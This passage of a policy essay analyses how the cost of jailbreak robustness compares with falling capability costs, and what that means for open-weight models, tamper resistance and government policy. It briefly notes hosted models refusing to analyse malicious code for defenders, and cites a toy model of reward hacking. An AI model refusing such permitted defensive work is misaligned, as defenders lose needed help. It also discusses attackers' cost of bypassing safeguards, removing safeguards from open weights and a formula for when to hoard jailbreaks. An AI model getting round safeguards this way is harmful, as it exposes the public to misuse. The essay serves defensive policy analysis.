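If repairs get only 1.5 times cheaper a year, the total bill halves in the first year but is higher than at the start by the third. Anyone who compared only the first two bills would conclude that the cost of robustness was halving every year. They would miss that the repair bill was doubling, because the cost of building and running the defence fell by more than the repair bill rose.

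In the long run, the repair bill rises if a is larger than r and falls if it is smaller. Making the bill fall as fast as the cost of capability is much harder. If capability gets 6 times cheaper each year and attackers' costs fall threefold, there are three times as many jailbreaks to repair, so each repair would have to get 18 times cheaper every year for the total bill to fall sixfold.

A good developer probably doesn't need a separate repair for every jailbreak. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected providers to have patched the exact wording of well-known ones. The underlying trick still worked in new wording. A developer that patches prompts one at a time faces more than 100 million combinations of FAR.AI's 67 building blocks. A repair that defeats a whole block saves a huge number of later repairs, although attackers will also invent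 new blocks.

### What others have forecast

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of how fast the costs of robustness and capability fall each year. Canale proposed measuring how the effort of making a model safe grows with its size, and found no paper that had measured this directly for a fixed safety target. Converting his exponent of 0.60 for adversarial training into a yearly rate would require assumptions about how fast models grow and methods improve.

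Canale also built a toy model in which, each round, an AI model grows, new failures appear, and correcting them uses up part of its capacity. He assumed that the number of jailbreaks grows more slowly than the model, with an exponent of 0.6, while reward hacking grows slightly faster, with an exponent of 1.15. Corrections eventually use up all the capacity, even though a curve fitted to the earlier rounds gives a reassuring exponent of 0.91. The inputs are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to fixing jailbreaks. If one type of attack takes more work to fix every year, it will eventually account for most of the total work, however little the others take.

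*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) makes a forecast more favourable to defenders, that any attacker whose ability stays fixed, such as a human, will become less effective as targets improve. The forecast is based on experiments with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, using four automated attacks. The attackers' success rose linearly with their score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For a given target, success was an S-shaped function of the gap in capability between attacker and target.

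Attackers can upgrade their models too. If an attacker uses an open-weight model that stays the same distance behind the target in capability, the success rate on this curve doesn't change. The evidence from human attackers is also less encouraging than the forecast, because in the public contest that the UK AI Security Institute analysed, a model's capability explained only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. A lower success rate also wouldn't show how much the developer had spent to achieve it.

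*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay with another toy model, gives a reason to think that repair bills are misleadingly low today. An attacker who finds a strong jailbreak can use it now or save it for a more capable model. Waiting risks losing it, because the developer may patch it or someone else may report it. If a jailbreak has a half-life of h months and models' capability doubles every τ months, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

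value = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works. The second assumes that each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value. The best delay is h / ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative, where h is the jailbreak's half-life and τ is the time capability takes to double. The essay uses 4.3 months for τ, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. With a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait 13 months, which nearly doubles the jailbreak's expected value. With a half-life under three months, the attacker should use it immediately.

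Fast repairs therefore also make hoarding pointless. But if skilled attackers are hoarding jailbreaks now, a developer could see few attacks for a year and then face many at once when it releases a much better model. There is no direct evidence of how common hoarding is. According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups hoard jailbreaks, just as governments and companies stockpile software flaws.

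### Which assumptions change the answer

Two more factors belong in the repair bill. Attackers may spend more as models become more useful to them, and stronger safeguards may make each new jailbreak harder to find. If attack spending grows m-fold a year and jailbreaks become s times harder to find, the repair bill changes each year by a factor of

(a × m) / (r × s)

Starting again from invented values of 3 for a, 1.5 for r and 1 for both m and s, small changes reverse the result.

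| Change in assumptions | Repair bill each year |
|---|---|
| None | Doubles |
| Attackers spend twice as much each year | Quadruples |
| Stronger safeguards make jailbreaks 4 times harder to find each year | Halves |
| Repairs get 6 times cheaper each year | Halves |
| Jailbreaks get 4 times harder to find and repairs 6 times cheaper | Falls 8-fold |

Making jailbreaks harder to find or making repairs cheaper would each be enough to reduce the total cost of repairs. Both would be needed for that cost to fall faster than the cost of capability if capability gets cheaper sixfold, and even both together would fall short of a 60-fold drop. If the cost of capability falls only 1.9-fold a year, either one would be enough to outpace it. These results also understate the defender's costs, because the formula leaves out the money spent making jailbreaks harder to find.

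Of these numbers, r is probably the most uncertain. Automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, and AI agents that design training methods, could make repairs much cheaper. But if people still have to confirm each jailbreak, judge its severity and decide what to block, their wages will limit how far the cost can fall.

A developer's size can also change the answer. Suppose two companies' repair bills both double from $2 million to $4 million in a year, while their classifier overhead falls from 23.7% to 1% of the cost of running their models. The larger company spends $500 million a year running its models, so its classifier bill falls from about $119 million to $5 million, and its combined bill falls 13-fold. The smaller company spends $5 million, so it saves only about $1.1 million on classifiers, less than the increase in repairs, and its combined bill rises by about a quarter.

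## What would a widening or narrowing gap mean for open-weight models?

If robustness gets cheaper more slowly than capability, more developers will be able to build a dangerous model than can afford to protect one. Closing that gap would have a limited benefit, because developers so far know how to protect only hosted models well. Safeguards on a hosted model delay misuse until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities, which has recently taken four to seven months for hacking skills. Cheap tamper resistance for open-weight models would extend the delay, but probably by no more than a year or two.

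### What the delay is for

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments should plan around the adaptation buffer. She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whichever models are best at the time. These keep getting more expensive to build, so a government can find their developers by looking for enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target is a set level of skill, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, which gets cheaper to reach every year.

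The risk of misuse comes mostly from fixed capabilities. A government that wanted to keep such a capability away from every terrorist would have to monitor more people and more ordinary hardware each year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until officials have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land.

Toner would use the delay to strengthen defences. She suggests that developers could give defenders more time by waiting before they publish open equivalents of the best closed models, and that better forecasts could let defenders start earlier. When OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, she considered that forecast clear enough for defenders to start preparing.

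The buffer for a capability ends on the earliest of three dates:

- when someone shares a cheap jailbreak for a leading model
- when a poorly protected hosted model gains the same capability
- when an open-weight model does

Better safeguards on the leading models can postpone only the first.

### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how old capabilities can spread while the leading developers stay ahead. They write a model's performance, p, as a function of the money spent on training compute, i:

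p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a, so reaching a fixed performance p takes less money each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A fixed investment i also buys a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. As an example of the access effect, training a model to correctly classify 93% of the images in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year.

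Suppose a leading developer spends $1 billion to reach some dangerous capability first, and the cost then falls sixfold a year. A company with $30 million could afford it in just under two years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 in a little over six. By then the leader would have moved on to new capabilities, which is why Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to discover most dangers first.

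The hobbyist won't have to wait six years, because a better-funded developer will publish a model sooner. The length of the buffer therefore depends on the best-funded developer willing to release its weights. If the cost falls sixfold a year, it falls only about 2.1-fold in five months, so a developer five months behind the leader would have to spend nearly half as much as the leader did unless it had a shortcut.

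Distillation may be that shortcut. According to a 2026 joint report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. If so, catching those accounts sooner could lengthen the buffer, though nobody seems to have estimated by how much.

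The leading companies can also use their advantage for defence, by using their newest models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biology, where even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one. Some biological tools also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much as GPT-3. A dangerous tool of that kind could appear first outside the leading companies, leaving no head start for defence.

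### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but withheld it from general release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It was the first model that could build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish without help. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one with that ability would appear between early August and early November.

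| Date | Event | Who could use the capability |
|---|---|---|
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Selected defenders |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | The public, but behind classifiers |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | People with access through Z.ai |
| About August 28 | GLM-5.3's weights are due | Anyone who can rent a large server |
| By about April 2027 | Small models catch up, if they still take a year | Anyone with a top home graphics card |

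The last row is a projection. The fourth row is based on Z.ai's announcement, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. The open weights would therefore come out about 143 days, or 4.7 months, after Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 did not fully match the leading models. By Z.ai's own figures, it scored 54.4% on the test built from Chrome flaws, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but the best closed models did better. The lag also varies by subject. CAISI found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was about six months behind in general ability and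 four in security.

Fable 5's safeguards account for the last 80 of the 143 days, because without them the public would have had the capability on June 9. (The model was offline for 18 of those 80 days.) This is a rough measure of the delay that Anthropic's thousands of hours of testing produced. But the UK AI Security Institute had needed only six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, another strong hacking model from April. A skilled attacker may therefore have had much of the capability since the spring, so the buffer was probably longer for novices than for experts.

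Defenders did use the time. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview, according to the company's article *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). But someone has to write a fix for each one, and every user has to install it. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw is in software that users haven't updated yet.

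Many organisations weren't ready. In October, South Korea's financial regulator linked suspected attacks by AI agents to breaches that exposed about 100,000 personal records at 16 financial firms. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that officials found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed, six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It isn't clear that the attacker needed anything as capable as GLM-5.3, since ordinary weaknesses may have been enough.

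### The weakest model sets the price

An attacker doesn't have to defeat the best-protected model. For any given task, the cost is

attacker's cost = lowest value of (cost of getting past safeguards + cost of running the model), over all models that can do the task

FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and over $14,200 for Fable 5. If both models can do a task, an attacker using this method pays about $58 to get past the safeguards, and would still pay that if Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to break. If only Fable 5 can do the task, the attacker pays over $14,200, and stronger safeguards from Anthropic would raise that price. Strong safeguards on a leading model are therefore most valuable for its newest capabilities, and become less valuable as less protected models catch up.

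An open-weight model limits what attackers must pay for anything it can do, because they can remove its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee report estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would take a few thousand dollars of computing, and whoever does it can share the altered version. Many attackers wouldn't need that version, because Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but the result is similar to what FAR.AI found for DeepSeek.

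The attacker in the Korean bank case seems to have used several models. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the security company CrowdStrike identified an automated hacking tool called ARTEX, along with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. We would expect to see this if attackers were moving to models with weaker safeguards. But there is no evidence that a better-protected model had refused the attacker first, and the attacker may have chosen these models because of price or habit.

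Displacement is probably incomplete, because some people will give up after a refusal and others will switch to a model that isn't good enough for the job. Those who move to a private copy become harder to catch. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, worries more about this than about the restricted frontier model. He expects criminals to manage teams of hacking agents that break into a network, stay there and spread with only occasional human attention.

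### If robustness gets cheaper more slowly

If training gets cheaper faster than jailbreak protection does, protection takes up a growing share of a newcomer's costs, and a small company would be tempted to skip it.

More developers also means a greater chance that at least one protects its model poorly, and attackers need only one such model. If each developer has an independent 80% chance of protecting its model adequately, three developers will all succeed about half the time, and ten will all succeed only 11% of the time.

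In the first few months, misuse would be limited mainly to people who can jailbreak a leading model. After four to seven months, it would spread to anyone who can find the least protected model that has caught up, whether hosted or open-weight. This delay could be shorter if the cost of fixing jailbreaks outgrows what the leading developers are willing to pay, because someone may then share a cheap jailbreak for a leading model before any other model catches up.

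Defenders would have to assume that attackers will soon have the same capability with no safeguards. For computer security, Toner suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure rework their defences and building the best models into widely used security software. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to produce vaccines quickly. She presents these as sketches, since she isn't an expert in either field.

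Leading developers could make protection cheaper for newcomers by sharing their classifier rules, training data and tests. This would help companies that want to protect their models and can't afford to, but it wouldn't persuade companies that don't want to. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and calls for more effort to reduce the harm that a given amount of spread causes.

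### If only hosted models get cheaper to protect

This case fits the current evidence best, since classifiers have become much cheaper to run while refusals are still easy to remove from open weights. If defenders' other costs also fell as fast as the cost of capability, even small hosted services could afford decent protection, and attackers would gain little by switching services.

Very few people could then misuse a new capability until an open-weight model caught up, after which anyone able to run that model could. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so in a common compressed format it needs about 380 gigabytes of memory, as much as 12 top consumer graphics cards have. Most people would use a model that size through a hosting company. These companies could run their own cheap classifiers, which might hold off casual misuse until smaller models caught up. But a more determined attacker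 would rent a server and install the weights directly.

Making hosted models more robust would stop helping past a certain point. If an attacker can download a model with the same capability in five months, a safeguard that lasts two years protects that capability no longer than one that lasts five months. Delaying attackers further would then require a later open release. Z.ai's two-week delay added about a tenth to the 129 days since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

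Two weeks is long enough to fix some software flaws but far too short to develop a vaccine. A buffer of four to seven months likewise helps much more in computer security than in biology. Leaving dangerous biology out of an open model's training data is therefore especially useful, and it is the one approach that has shown some lasting effect.

### If open weights can resist tampering

Suppose a developer spends $50 million training an open-weight model, and a new method makes its safeguards cost $5 million to remove. Few criminals could pay that. But if training costs fall sixfold a year, somebody could train an equivalent model without safeguards for $5 million after about 1.3 years. The original model's tamper resistance would add nothing after that, so it would lengthen the buffer by about a year. Raising the cost of removal to $20 million would shorten the useful period to about six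 months, because the cost of training an equivalent model would fall to that level sooner.

The higher figure still protects the public better, even though the second result looks odd. For the first six months, an attacker would need $20 million instead of $5 million, and after that the price would fall along with the cost of training. In both cases, tamper resistance can't force an attacker to pay more than the cost of training a new model.

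One wealthy group could also remove the safeguards and publish the modified model. Removal therefore has to be too expensive for the richest group that would publish, which is a much harder standard to meet than deterring an ordinary criminal. A government might pay the $5 million but would have less reason to publish the model.

Tamper resistance would also not protect models that people have already downloaded. It could protect only capabilities that open models gain later, and only if every developer of open models at that capability level used it, because attackers would otherwise choose a model without it.

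If all that worked, hospitals and researchers could keep powerful models on their own machines with much less risk to everyone else. But some defenders would be worse off. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused to analyse malicious code. A model with permanent refusals might have refused too, and the company couldn't have changed that.

### Release, restrict or adapt?

Open weights have large benefits, whatever their risks. AISI points out that users can keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it not to change without warning. Researchers also need access to weights for some safety work. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and spent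 at least $5,000 on each, but neither company has paid a Chinese developer.

Z.ai also argues that open models help defenders. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report its view that advanced defence tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not controlled by a few closed-model companies. This is a fair criticism of limited releases like that of Mythos Preview, which help the partners a company happens to select.

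In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, and by October the model had built working attacks on Firefox. These results weaken the view of some supporters of open weights that the danger has been exaggerated. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, pointed to Kimi K3's failures on the Chrome tests as evidence for that view.

The argument for restricting some releases is that nobody can recall published weights. A developer that delays a release can still publish later, so when it is unsure how dangerous a model is, waiting too long is a safer mistake than publishing too early. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI has a commercial interest in limiting open competitors, but that doesn't affect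 the argument about recall. The argument is weaker when an equally capable model is already public, because another one adds little for attackers.

People who favour resilience doubt that restrictions can last. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no bottleneck that stays as easy to find, because the compute needed for a given capability falls every year.

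For hacking, resilience seems the best long-term answer, because fixing a flaw stops attacks that exploit it, whichever model is used. But it works only if organisations install the fixes, and the Korean reviews suggest that many won't in time. Delaying access matters more in biology, where defences take years to build. Toner also accepts limited delays, but objects to trying to prevent access indefinitely. She concedes that adaptation might fail if several new dangers arrived within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly made models that people already had much better at hacking.

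### What governments are doing

In a report published on November 20, 2026, the House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, write that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Their main concern is dependence on Chinese models, which they compare to Huawei's network equipment. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. They warn that removing the models later would take years, as Smalley (2026) describes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They want the United States to build competitive open-weight models, track where Chinese ones are in use, share information about threats and punish developers that copy American models illicitly.

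These measures could reduce dependence without doing much about misuse. An American open-weight model with GLM-5.3's capabilities would be just as dangerous if its safeguards were as easy to remove, and criminals won't stop using Chinese models just because American companies do. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill in Congress takes a similar approach, promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones. Chinese industry experts in the state-run Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) called the investigation politically driven and warned it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

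A US executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Britain has no law requiring safeguards on open weights. Its National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI for defence, which fits the resilience approach.

The EU has gone further. Its AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. But the Act doesn't specify how hard a model's safeguards must be to remove.

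A compute threshold targets frontier models, so it catches fewer models with a given capability as the compute needed to train them falls. If training a model takes 3 × 10^25 operations this year and the compute needed falls sixfold by next year, training an equally capable model will then take 5 × 10^24, half the threshold of 10^25. The European Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but it would have to notice the model first, and by then the weights might already be public.

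China's government has encouraged open releases. The House report quotes a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Z.ai's delay and its early access for security partners were the company's own decisions, as far as its announcement shows. The House report also mentions accounts that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If the limits covered model weights, they could lengthen the buffer outside China by more than any of these Western measures, because most leading open-weight models are Chinese. The limits would also cut companies like Airbnb off from future versions of the models they use.
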